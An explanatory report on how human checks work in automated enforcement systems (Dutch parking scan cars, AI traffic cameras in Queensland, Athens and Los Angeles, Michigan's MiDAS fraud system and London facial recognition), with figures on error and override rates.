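Municipalities say that many of the fines they cancel were issued correctly. Amsterdam attributes 81.1% of its successful objections to drivers' mistakes that the city forgave, 8.4% to the scan or the interpretation of the data, and 7.6% to the permit database or data transmission. AutoWeek's *Lang niet elke boete die door een scanauto wordt uitgeschreven is terecht* gives the example of a driver who parked wrongly in a medical emergency and could later prove the emergency. The city cancels that fine even though it was issued correctly.

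The city of Rotterdam makes the same argument but publishes enough detail to test it. It issued about 600,000 fines in 2023 and upheld 76,500 objections.

| Reason for cancelling the fine | Share of upheld objections | Share of all fines |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency, for example towards a permit holder who registered the wrong plate | 29% | 3.7% |
| Case law, for example where a driver paid enough but for the wrong plate | 43% | 5.5% |
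| The bill went to the wrong person, for example the owner of a rented or stolen car | 19% | 2.4% |
| Possible enforcement error | 9% | 1.1% |

Rotterdam describes the first two groups, 72% of the cancelled fines, as leniency. But the city also explains that, under a Supreme Court ruling, a fine does not stand if the driver paid enough and merely entered the wrong plate. Cancelling such a fine isn't lenient, because the city would lose in court. The 19% is harder to classify because nobody had paid for the parking, but the person first billed didn't owe the money. In rental cases, the city sends a new bill to the person who hired the car.

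Excluding the 29% that Rotterdam forgave, about 54,000 fines were cancelled, or 9% of all those issued. Also excluding bills sent to the wrong person leaves about 40,000, or 6.6%. Possible mistakes by the city account for 1.1%, and even that includes some generous decisions, because Rotterdam upholds every objection if the photographs show people in the car. So "one in ten" is a reasonable estimate, at least in Rotterdam, of how many fines can't be upheld against the person who receives them, but a poor one of how often the camera or the operator made a mistake. These figures leave out wrong fines that nobody contested.

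Even the most careful operator could not have caught most of these cases. If a driver pays for the wrong plate, the register has no payment for the car in the photograph, and nothing in the photograph reveals the mistake. Rotterdam has therefore had to look for remedies earlier in the process. In mid-2023 it linked parking zones so that a driver who selects the wrong zone but pays enough no longer gets a fine. Its app for visitors' parking now shows the vehicle's details when someone enters a plate, so a resident who expects a grey Skoda can spot a typing error.

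The success rate also depends on local policy, so a city can lower it by forgiving less, without making its fines more accurate. Rotterdam often forgives permit holders who have the wrong plate in the system. In Groningen, businesses can link up to five plates to their parking account but must activate the right one, and some have received €82 fines for forgetting. OOG Groningen's *Geen actie uit Stadhuis tegen ‘vinkjesboete’* (2026) reports that the city declined to change the system because it believes many of these businesses are avoiding the cost of a second permit. A court was similarly strict with a Zwolle resident who had two cars and one permit and got €81 fines on two consecutive days. According to Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026), it held that permit holders must activate the right plate themselves.

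### Objecting while the bill falls due

A driver has six weeks to object to the municipality, online or by post, and can then go to an administrative court. None of the nine municipalities that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens questioned in January 2025 mentioned the scan car in the notice, and only one told drivers that they could see the photographs. The authority calls the objection procedures time-consuming but gives no average duration. For most objections, municipal tax law gives the city until the end of the calendar year in which it received them to decide.

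Payment terms for parking fines in the study ranged from 14 to 30 days, compared with eight weeks for a traffic fine. In seven of the nine municipalities, drivers had to pay by the deadline even if they objected, though some of the seven changed this during 2025. In a letter that Gemeente Utrecht (2025) released, a driver complained that payment was due by 8 February although objections were possible until 19 February, and that the notice didn't make this clear. Drivers who pay first can still object, and they get their money back if they win.

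It is unclear how often software decides the objections. The press statement calls the procedures "often automated", but the study documents only that municipalities outsource them. If a company answered objections automatically, drivers might never get to explain their side to a person, since the operator at the first check had only the photographs.

### Fines that arrive in a stack

Officers on foot used to leave the ticket under the windscreen wiper, where the driver would find it the same day. Notices based on scans arrive days later, by post or in the government's digital mailbox. Meanwhile, the scan car keeps returning, in one municipality at least once every 24 hours. If a permit lapses unnoticed and the car is fined every day, a driver whose first letter takes five days to arrive will already owe €394 in enforcement costs alone. A driver who misses a digital notice can take even longer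 to find out, because the first reminder goes to the same mailbox and a paper letter follows only after that.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes a resident who reported a new number plate, which the municipality failed to record properly. The resident got nine unjustified fines and a wheel clamp, and had to object to each fine separately even though the municipality had made the mistake. In one large city, a car with more than five unpaid fines can be clamped. The owner then has 24 hours to pay the fines plus €158, or the city tows the car for another €461.

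Five of the nine municipalities had an automatic limit or alarm for repeated fines, which the authority calls a circuit breaker. Some offer little protection. One city's limit of five fines a day would still allow fifteen in three days, all due within two weeks. Rotterdam has used a better method since May 2024. If a car collects a certain number of fines within a set period, the system holds them back while staff review them and try to phone the driver, who can then explain before any bills go out. The driver doesn't have to object to get this review.

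### The government's answer

On 9 April 2026, the day the study appeared, the member of parliament Schilder (2026) asked the government thirteen questions in *Vragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*. Schilder asked, among other things, whether a human check should be compulsory before each fine, whether largely automated objection procedures were desirable, and whether drivers deserved compensation.

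The interior minister, Pieter Heerma (2026), in *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*, answered two months later that parking enforcement was the municipalities' responsibility. He announced no national measures, declined to call the municipalities to account and said he didn't know which of them used scan cars. On compulsory checks, he replied that the municipalities in the study already had a human assess each case, and that this didn't rule out mistakes. Both statements are true, and because a human assesses each case, Article 22 of the GDPR helps these drivers only if they can show that the check was a sham. But he set no standard for the time or information an operator should have. On automated objections he said only that people could also write by post, and on compensation that a successful objection cancels the bill and leads to a refund.

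Changes since then have been piecemeal. The authority had found that more than half of the municipalities in its study were missing from the national register of government algorithms (Algoritmeregister), and it announced a check of all municipalities for 1 July 2026. The register's entry for one municipality that uses camera cars to check both parking and waste collection was last changed on 30 June. In September, Schilder questioned ministers again, about a court ruling that switching on the hazard lights during a quick pick-up doesn't exempt a driver from paying.

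## AI traffic cameras in Queensland, Athens and Los Angeles

In the Australian state of Queensland, the auditor has published how many phone and seatbelt camera cases were left after each human check, but the transport minister gave parliament no figure for successful challenges. Dutch cities, by contrast, publish how many parking fines drivers overturn, but not how many flags their operators reject beforehand. Athens and Los Angeles also use AI cameras to fine drivers, and both have a backlog of human work, which comes before the fine in Athens and after it in Los Angeles.

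### Two checks in Queensland

Queensland has used AI traffic cameras to fine drivers since November 2021. The Department of Transport and Main Roads runs the programme, and a private vendor owns the cameras and the image-recognition software. State law requires an authorised officer to adjudicate each case before a notice goes out. The law also bars drivers from holding a phone or resting it on any part of the body, even if it is switched off. A photograph is therefore fairly strong evidence, because the officer only has to see where the phone is.

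The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), written by the consultancy IIS Partners, describes how the system handles each photograph. Roadside software looks for phones and missing seatbelts and discards photographs that show neither. An employee of the vendor then checks each photograph the software flags. If the employee agrees with the software, the case goes to the Queensland Revenue Office (QRO), which administers the fines, and QRO staff review it two more times.

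The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024, when the programme had 9 portable cameras and 12 fixed lanes.

| Stage | Cases | Rejected at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software assesses the photographs | 208.4 million | 98.7% |
| Vendor's staff review the flags | 2.7 million | about 95% |
| QRO staff review the remaining cases | 137,000 | about 17% |
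| Fines issued | 114,000 | |

The software can assess one photograph twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so the first figure is larger than the number of photographs. The total for fines includes some that the authorities later withdrew. WhichCar, an Australian motoring site, put the revenue at more than A$137 million, which works out at about A$1,200 a fine.

The vendor's staff and QRO's staff review different cases, so their override rates alone don't show that the vendor's staff are stricter or QRO's more lenient. The vendor's staff review everything the software flags, while QRO reviews only the cases they have accepted. QRO also has more information. Software crops the vendor's pictures to protect people's identities, whereas QRO can look up the vehicle's registration and any seatbelt exemption. QRO may therefore reject some cases because the person wasn't wearing a belt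 but was exempt, which the vendor's employee couldn't have known.

### How the filter setting changes the override rate

Image-recognition software usually scores each picture for how likely it is to show an offence. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and a person reviews only the pictures that score above it. A high threshold gives reviewers a short list of fairly clear cases but misses many real offences, and lowering it enough to catch nearly all of them also sends reviewers pictures of a great many innocent drivers.

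Suppose cameras take a million photographs, 600 of which show an offence. The invented figures below compare two thresholds for the same software. In both cases, the reviewers recognise every real offence but accept one wrong flag in a hundred.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 500 | 10,000 |
| Flags that show an offence | 400 | 580 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 9,420 |
| Offences the software misses | 200 | 20 |
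| Override rate | 20% | 93% |
| Wrong flags that become fines | 1 | 94 |

Lowering the threshold raises the reviewers' override rate from 20% to 93%, even though they are equally careful at both thresholds. It also raises the share of fines that are wrong from one in 400 to about one in seven, because even careful reviewers make a fair number of mistakes when they see thousands of wrong flags.

The 95% figure for Queensland's vendor reflects a low threshold of this kind. According to the Queensland Audit Office, the large number of reviews lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy is still improving. The vendor's staff had about 7,400 flags to review per day and would inevitably reject most of them.

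QRO's 17% fits the same pattern. If all 114,000 fines were correct and all 23,000 cases that QRO rejected were wrong, the vendor's staff saw about 2.59 million wrong flags and passed on less than 1% of them. That error rate per picture is low, but there were so many wrong flags that the ones they missed made up a sixth of the cases QRO received, which is a good argument for the second check.

Under the same assumption about the rejected cases, about 1,200 of the 114,000 fines would be wrong if QRO's staff missed one wrong case in twenty. The audit didn't test the reviewers' accuracy, so the real number could be higher or lower.

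### What the Queensland auditor found missing

The Queensland Audit Office concluded that the transport department was not effectively managing some of the ethical risks of its cameras. The department had mainly assessed privacy and had never done the full ethical risk assessment that state policy requires. It had several safeguards, including the human reviews, but had not assessed whether they were complete or effective. It also had no central list of the AI systems it used. The department agreed to the auditor's recommendations.

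The cameras started in 2021 and the requirement for an ethical assessment dates from September 2024, so WhichCar was too harsh in reporting that the programme had bypassed required ethical checks before its launch. The auditor complained that the department still hadn't done the assessment a year after the requirement began. The transport minister, Brent Mickelberg, replied that the existing arrangements were "well-positioned to manage ethical risks". The audit had used almost the same words, but added that the department still needed to confirm that the arrangements worked.

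The department audits the software every week by checking its results against human assessments. This can reveal where the software and the reviewers disagree, but if both make the same mistake, the comparison will count it as a success. In 2022 the privacy consultants recommended a long-term analysis of how accurate the adjudicators' own decisions were. In their 2024 assessment, they found that quality checks were in place but that nobody had done this analysis.

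Nobody could now audit most of the rejected flags, because the vendor deletes a picture soon after its employee finds no offence. This protects the driver's privacy but also destroys the evidence of any mistaken rejection. At the time of the 2024 assessment, QRO kept all its pictures, including those of drivers it had cleared, so an auditor could have sampled them. The consultants advised QRO to delete pictures without an offence unless it had a legitimate reason to keep them. Checking the accuracy of its own staff seems to be such a reason, at least for a small sample.

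In February 2025 Michael Berkman, a member of the state parliament, asked Mickelberg for the software's error rates in testing, the share of fines that drivers contested, and the share they contested successfully. He also asked what rules QRO's officers used to decide whether an offence had occurred. The answer, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), contains no figures and no rules. Mickelberg said that his department no longer held the procedures and referred Berkman to the Treasurer.

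### Unchecked flags in Athens

Greece is testing eight AI cameras in and around Athens. One of them photographed a driver on Syngrou Avenue who, according to the police, wasn't wearing a seatbelt. He faced a €350 fine and a month without his licence. The newspaper Ta Nea reported that he had filed an objection, saying he was wearing the belt but two-thirds of the photograph was too dark to show it. He also said the recorded time was wrong.

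By May 2026 the eight cameras had produced 1,219 fines, of which 17 were under re-examination. Police sources told Ta Nea that it wasn't rare for traffic officers reviewing the video to find that it didn't confirm the software's flag.

According to leaked figures in Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts*, which draws on Greek media, the cameras raised about 13,000 flags in April and May. Staff reviewed 5,500 of them and upheld 400, or about 7%. The article gives an approval rate of 3%, but that divides the 400 by all 13,000 flags, including the 7,500 that nobody had reviewed.

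Even the 7% figure makes the software look worse than it was. Of the 5,100 rejected flags, 3,800 were for speeding, based on a car's average speed between two points. Greek law doesn't yet provide for fines on that basis, so the authorities automatically dropped all of these flags, even though the drivers may well have been speeding.

That leaves 1,700 flags for phones, seatbelts and similar offences, assuming that none of the 400 upheld flags relied on average speed. Officers rejected 1,300 of them, or about 76%. The software mistook dark objects for phones and misread drivers who were vaping or changing gear. In some pictures a dark shirt hid the seatbelt strap, and in others the software reported an unbelted passenger in an empty seat. The cameras also accurately recorded drivers in a bus or emergency lane who had a good excuse, because they were letting an ambulance pass or a police officer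 had waved them there.

In Queensland, human reviewers rejected about 96% of the software's flags over the two stages, yet the auditor described the filter as supporting an efficient review. Carscoops calls the Athens cameras, which had a lower rejection rate of 76%, "spectacularly bad at their one job". The rates don't show which software is better, because the two systems may use very different thresholds. The systems differ more clearly in staffing. Queensland's vendor had enough people to review 2.7 million flags in a year, while the Greek police reviewed fewer than half of 13,000 in two months. If the speeding cases needed no human judgment, the police may have looked closely at only 1,700.

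At that pace the backlog would grow by more than 120 flags a day. Unreviewed flags don't lead to fines as long as the police check each flag before issuing one. The danger is that officers will rush the checks to clear the backlog, or that the government will decide to issue fines without them.

The Greek government presents the pilot as a success. According to Carscoops, the authorities said on the public broadcaster ERT that 2,453 fines were confirmed between late March and late May. Drivers had filed 420 objections, and the state had accepted 52, mostly because of medical emergencies.

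| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fines confirmed | 2,453 | |
| Objections filed | 420 | 17% of fines |
| Objections accepted | 52 | 12% of objections, 2% of fines |

These figures don't match the leaked ones. The government counted six times as many fines, and the difference of about a week between the periods can hardly explain that. The two sets may cover different cameras or offences, or the leak may be incomplete. Until someone reconciles them, the 76% is a rough indication at best.

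Even if both sets are accurate, the low number of accepted objections doesn't show that the cameras are reliable, contrary to the government's claim. Drivers can object only to flags that have survived the police check, so the 52 accepted objections reflect the work of both the cameras and the officers. That number also depends on how lenient the authorities are, as in the Dutch cities. Greek drivers objected about as often as Dutch drivers do to parking fines, but won far less often. An official who decides an objection using the same dark photograph as the first officer may repeat that officer's mistake.

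### The queue in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, cameras on buses are used to detect cars parked in bus lanes or at bus stops. LA Metro, the county's transit agency, runs the buses, and Hayden AI supplies the cameras. For each suspected violation, the system sends a video and a photograph of the number plate to the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT), where an officer reviews them before a ticket goes out. Before the cameras, officers wrote about 570 tickets a month for blocking bus lanes. The figures in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered cameras gave out nearly 10,000 tickets along L.A. bus routes* (2025) total 9,774 tickets for the four weeks from mid-March 2025.

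On 24 September 2026, Chris Orsi and Sarah Haruko were driving along Sixth Street in downtown Los Angeles and wanted to turn right into a friend's garage. They say they moved into the bus lane and stopped briefly while pedestrians crossed and the garage door opened, and a bus passed them on the left. About a week later they got a $293 ticket for parking in the lane. FOX 11's *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket* reports that the city's video ends before the car turns, while the couple's dashcam shows them entering the garage seconds after the bus passed.

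Haruko asked the city to involve a human who could "look at the whole context of the situation". LA Metro says an officer reviews the evidence before each ticket is issued. But in a video that stops too early, a car waiting to turn looks much like a parked one, just as a van making a delivery looks parked to a Dutch operator. The couple had evidence in their own car that could correct the mistake, but LADOT could see it only after they contested the ticket. They did, and were told a decision could take six to eight months.

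LADOT had expected this delay. In April 2025, a budget letter from the City of Los Angeles (2025) warned that the backlog of contested parking tickets was already growing. With fewer staff, the city would start to miss the deadlines in state law, and the tickets would be dismissed automatically. LADOT's *Transportation-Managed Revenue-Generating Programs* (2026) reported in February that cuts had brought review times close to the legal limit. Both documents treat dismissals mainly as lost revenue.

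An automatic dismissal would help the driver, but it wouldn't be a corrective override, because nobody would have examined the case. It would cancel correct and mistaken tickets alike. If Los Angeles publishes a success rate for contested tickets, the city would need to count these dismissals separately. Otherwise, the rate would reflect the backlog of cases more than the accuracy of the cameras.

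LADOT's *Automated Bus Lane Enforcement Program Proposed Spending Plan* (2026) reports 115,890 tickets and $19.6 million in revenue for February to December 2025, and the California State Assembly's *AB 1837* (2026) reports 127,437 tickets for the first full year. Neither official document gives the number of tickets that drivers contested, the number that LADOT dismissed, or the number of camera flags that its officers rejected.

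The revenue doesn't show how many tickets LADOT reduced or dismissed. At $293 each, the 115,890 tickets would have brought in about $34 million, and the city collected roughly 58% of that. The rest includes unpaid tickets as well as any reductions or dismissals, and there is no way to separate them.

California law requires transit agencies to evaluate their bus cameras. The evaluation must cover effectiveness, privacy, traffic, costs, revenue and changes in the number of tickets, but it doesn't have to cover tickets issued in error. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Video imaging of parking violations* (2026) found that some agencies hadn't done the evaluation and that others had provided little real analysis. One agency, AC Transit in the San Francisco Bay Area, had assessed the effect on privacy by noting that no ticketed driver had complained about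 it. The committee rejected this reasoning, which resembles the Western Australian minister's claim that drivers who didn't appeal had accepted their guilt.

A later audit of rejected flags would be difficult in California too, since agencies must destroy video within 15 days if it contains no evidence of a violation. If they issue a ticket, they may keep the video until 60 days after the case is closed, so a slow review shouldn't deprive the driver of the evidence.

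The number of cameras is growing. Mass Transit's *LADOT, city of Chicago advance automated bus lane enforcement* reports that LADOT has put them on its own DASH buses, with fines from 2 January 2027, and that its staff will review every potential violation. In its spending plan, LADOT asked for a hearing examiner, a traffic officer and two clerks for each additional camera route, at a cost of about $308,000. It ranked this request fourth among its priorities. Its first priority was the return of 100 traffic officers, who it said would bring in more money than they cost.

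### What the driver has to do

| | Queensland | Athens | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | About A$1,200 on average | €350 and a month without a licence, for a seatbelt offence | $293 for a first offence |
| Human checks before the fine | One at the vendor, two at QRO | Traffic police | A LADOT officer |
| First step for the driver | Ask QRO for a review, or choose court | File an objection | Ask LADOT for an initial review |

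A driver in Los Angeles can watch the video for free. The driver has 21 days from the ticket to request an initial review, according to Orange County Superior Court's *Information on Appeal of Parking Citation* (2024). If LADOT upholds the ticket, the driver can request a hearing, in person or in writing. West Hollywood, a neighbouring city with the same bus cameras, gives drivers another 21 days to do so, according to its *Parking Citation Appeals*. They must pay the fine first unless they have a very low income. After the hearing, they have 30 days to appeal to the Superior Court, where filing costs $25.

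LADOT (2025) says it confirms violations, issues tickets and manages the reviews and hearings, so the court is the first step outside the agency's own process. Orsi and Haruko could wait six to eight months for the first of three decisions.

In Queensland the driver gets copies of the photographs and can send QRO a query or ask it to review the fine. The reviewer works for the same office whose staff have already approved the case twice. A review may be enough if the driver has new evidence, such as a seatbelt exemption missing from the register. It is less likely to help if the dispute is about what the picture shows.

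A driver who wants someone outside the transport department to decide the case has to choose court, where the department is responsible for the prosecution. The driver has to choose court before paying the fine, as the lawyer Avinash Singh said of Australian camera fines.

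## Unemployment fraud penalties in Michigan

In the parking and traffic systems described so far, a person checks each flag before a fine goes out. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency imposed most of its fraud penalties without that check. Its new $47 million computer system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), flagged claimants, recorded findings of fraud and sent the bills. In other cases, an employee took some part. The agency later reviewed both groups, so there are figures on how many penalties were wrong with and without human involvement.

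### From a mismatch to a $9,000 bill

MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with records from employers and other public bodies. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, described the system's programmed rules, or logic trees, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). These rules led to a finding of fraud if the claimant gave certain answers or didn't return the questionnaire. The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

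Michigan's penalty for unemployment fraud was four times the disputed benefits, the highest in the country, and the claimant also had to repay the benefits. The agency could collect the debt by intercepting tax refunds or by making an employer deduct it from the claimant's pay, which is called wage garnishment.

Theresa Martin of Kewadin had a part-time job in 2013 and drew about $2,000 in unemployment benefits. According to Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016), she had to report her pay every week, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided each payment by two. Her employer reported what she actually earned each week. If she earned $120 one week and $200 the next, she would have reported $160 for each. Her total would have been right, but she would have appeared to have hidden $40 in the second week.

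MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud, and the state billed Martin almost $9,000. Repayment plus a fourfold penalty is five times the disputed amount, so the agency was probably disputing about $1,800 of her $2,000 in benefits. Frightened, Martin paid part of the bill, and the state also took her tax refund. She didn't learn the details of the accusation until the very end. In April 2016, about a year and a half after the letter arrived, an administrative law judge heard the case and dismissed it almost immediately. Martin then had to call the agency repeatedly to get her $5,200 back.

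### How averaging creates a false mismatch

Martin had averaged her pay over two weeks. The agency also averaged pay, but over thirteen weeks, by spreading the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly across the weeks in it. This practice is known as income spreading.

Suppose a man earns $650 a week for the first eight weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and claims benefits of $300 a week for the remaining five. He truthfully reports no earnings for those five weeks. His employer, also truthfully, reports paying him $5,200 for the quarter, an average of $400 a week over the 13 weeks.

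| | Actual weekly earnings | Weekly earnings after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 8, working | $650 | $400 |
| Weeks 9 to 13, on benefits | $0 | $400 |

He now appears to have concealed $2,000 in earnings while on benefits. If earning $400 a week disqualifies him, the agency will demand that he repay $1,500 in benefits and pay a $6,000 penalty, for a total of $7,500 before interest.

This error affects anyone who works for part of a quarter and truthfully reports no earnings for the rest, as people who lose their jobs normally do. The Sixth Circuit described the same rule in an earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), in which a week without reported income, in a quarter with earnings, automatically led to a finding of fraud. The court was taking the claimants' allegations as true at that stage, but the agency has since acknowledged the averaging, which the U.S. Department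 of Labor disallowed.

Missing records caused other wrong findings, which the Detroit Free Press investigated in an article that Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Nathan Gazza of Marquette had faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a filing system that MiDAS couldn't read. Robert Kester had correctly reported that he quit his job, and the agency's representative conceded at his hearing that he had committed no fraud. In April 2014, sixteen months before the agency stopped the computer-only findings, the judge in his case blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS.

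### Findings with and without staff

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results of its review in stages. Associated Press (2017) reported results for the first batch of computer-only cases in January. In May, the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covered about half of the 28,000 cases in which staff had been involved. In August, its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final totals.

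| | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Some staff involvement, first batch | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Computer alone, final total | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final total | 22,589 | 44% |

In the final totals, the agency reversed about 70% of the 62,784 findings against people who hadn't appealed. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases.

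Cases that involved staff had roughly half the error rate of those that didn't, but staff involvement may not explain the difference. The agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, and it didn't say in its announcements which ones went to an investigator. If investigators received the cases with the strongest evidence, their error rate would be lower even if they approved every fraud finding. If they received the puzzling cases, the comparison would understate how much they reduced errors.

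Error rates can vary a lot even among cases decided by computer alone. If the final total of 40,195 such cases includes the first 22,427, the agency reversed 93% of the first batch and about 74% of the later ones. Either the cases differed or the reviewers became stricter.

The review also covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out any flags that investigators had rejected. If investigators had received 100 flags of the same quality as the computer-only findings, 85 of them wrong, they would have had to reject about 73 of the wrong flags and keep all 15 correct ones to reach an error rate of 44%. That would be effective screening, but investigators who rejected nothing would have the same error rate if 44% of the flags they received were wrong. The number of rejected flags would help to distinguish these two cases, but the agency's figures don't include it.

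The agency also did not define what staff had to do. In May it referred to "some level of staff involvement", and in August to cases that went to an investigator "for further review or action". Both descriptions could cover anything from a few clicks to a full investigation. The number of cases in the group fell from about 28,000 to 22,589 between the two announcements, perhaps because the agency removed cases that had gone to appeal.

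The reasons for reversal better explain why staff got so many cases wrong. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in the May figures, and all other reasons together affected only about 13% of the findings reviewed. An investigator who carefully applied the averaging rule would have repeated the computer's mistake. To catch it, the investigator needed a weekly breakdown of wages from the employer, which the agency often had difficulty getting even during the review. In another 15% of reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, which it could have tried before imposing the penalty.

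A reversed finding doesn't necessarily mean the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some guilty people probably benefited. It also said that in most reversals the person had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. Those people still owed something, but not the fourfold penalty, because a mismatch between two records can't show that someone lied.

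### Trying to reach a human

The agency sent the first notice of a fraud case to the online account that the claimant used to manage benefits. People had little reason to open these accounts after finding work. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the case of Teddy Broe, who had stopped using his account by the time the agency ruled against him in July 2014. He missed the deadline to appeal, and penalties and interest came to more than $8,000. In April 2015 he wrote to the agency explaining why he hadn't responded. The agency took his tax refunds in May. It at first rejected his appeal as late, but reconsidered and found in his favour in November.

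Martin's lawyer, Mark Risk, told Northern Express that he once cross-examined a caseworker about why the agency sent the accusation online but the demand for payment by post. She answered that people weren't looking at their accounts. An agency spokeswoman defended the online notices, saying the agency encouraged people to keep checking their accounts for up to six years after their benefits ended. But an April 2016 audit by the state's Auditor General found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so the accused couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

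Those who did see the questionnaire might not have realised what was at stake. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that the forms didn't adequately inform people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. The forms had room for a statement and evidence, but it was hard for people to respond to an accusation they didn't know about. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the April 2016 audit also told the agency to explain its accusations better and gather more information before finding fraud.

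Calling the agency seldom worked either. The Auditor General found that 89% of 263,726 calls in two separate weeks of 2014 went unanswered, according to Michigan Building Trades' *News Briefs*. The agency objected that this figure counted every attempt, and said it was 50% for unique calls. According to a statement from Michigan House Democrats, 28% of the answered calls ended with the caller giving up on hold. If that percentage applies to the same two weeks, about 8% of attempts led to a conversation.

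Some people called the unit that was collecting the money. Its head, Debra Singleton, testified that her staff told callers with questions about a fraud finding or an appeal to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy didn't allow transfers between toll-free numbers. Nobody was answering the customer service line, and neither Singleton nor her staff had the power to stop a collection.

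Protesting on time didn't guarantee a prompt review. In December 2014, the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested online before the deadline. The state's hearing office returned his case to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before properly reviewing his evidence. In September, the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later repaid him. The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

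Judges could correct a finding, and often did. A February 2016 audit found that they had upheld the agency in only 8% of appeals about alleged misrepresentation. They dismissed 64% of the cases and sent 22% back to the agency. Some reports gave the error rate as 92%, which is too high because sending a case back doesn't settle whether the person committed fraud. The larger problem was that a judge's decision corrected only one case and left the faulty rule in place for everyone else.

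### Refunds and lawsuits

The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, ended computer-only fraud findings in August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, who led the agency's policy group, later testified that his advice against the fraud logic trees had gone "unheeded". In September the U.S. Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had found no such restriction in the rules, but in November the department formally found a violation. The agency kept MiDAS but assigned fraud findings to trained staff. In December 2016 the state legislature passed a bill to put this change into law.

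By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million, and the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that penalties and interest in the state's contingent fund had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

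Bauserman sued in September 2015, arguing that the state had taken people's property without due process. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, but only for people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, six months before he filed. This excluded many who had lost money during the system's first seventeen months. In 2022 the court ruled that the remaining claimants could seek damages under the state constitution, and State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October.

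The federal case, *Cahoo*, was less successful against the officials. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let a due process claim against them go forward. But by 2023 only four claimants remained, and the evidence showed that each had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before losing any money. On those facts, the court held that no clearly established law had forbidden what Moffett-Massey and Geskey did, and granted them immunity. It didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

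During the pandemic, the agency made the opposite mistake with MiDAS. It removed fraud controls to process a flood of claims faster, and auditors later estimated that $10.2 billion had gone to people who were or might have been ineligible, according to Bridge Michigan. In November 2022, the agency awarded the consultancy Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. The agency's director, Julia Dale, expected the new system to take two years once the contract was final, which meant 2025 at the earliest. The agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (December 2023) still listed MiDAS as a system "to be replaced".

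## Live facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with those of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, used it in trials from 2016 and has used it routinely since January 2020. An officer may approach a matched person within a minute, whereas people accused of fraud in Michigan could spend months trying to reach somebody who could help them. Officers look at every match before stopping anyone, so nobody has to ask for a human. The outcome for a wrongly matched person depends on whether the officers notice the mistake and, if they don't, how hard it is to convince them.

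### From the camera to the officer

The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe how the system works under the policy the force adopted in September 2024. The police first draw up a watchlist. Depending on the purpose of the deployment, it can include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people subject to court orders, and missing people. By October 2026 a typical list had about 18,500 names.

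The cameras are usually on a van. Software converts each passing face into a set of numbers, compares it with everyone on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system raises an alert. The threshold was 0.6 until June 2024 and has been 0.64 since late July 2024. A score of 0.64 doesn't mean there is a 64% chance that the match is right. With a higher threshold, the system raises fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

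A longer watchlist also produces more false matches, because each added person is someone else a passer-by might resemble. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 tests, at a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly matched about one face in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 people and one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000.

An operator watches the live footage to check that the system is working and to support other officers on the street. The software blurs every face that hasn't triggered an alert, so the operator can't spot a wanted person it has missed. Specially trained engagement officers compare the passer-by's picture with the one on the watchlist and decide whether the match is credible and whether to act on it.

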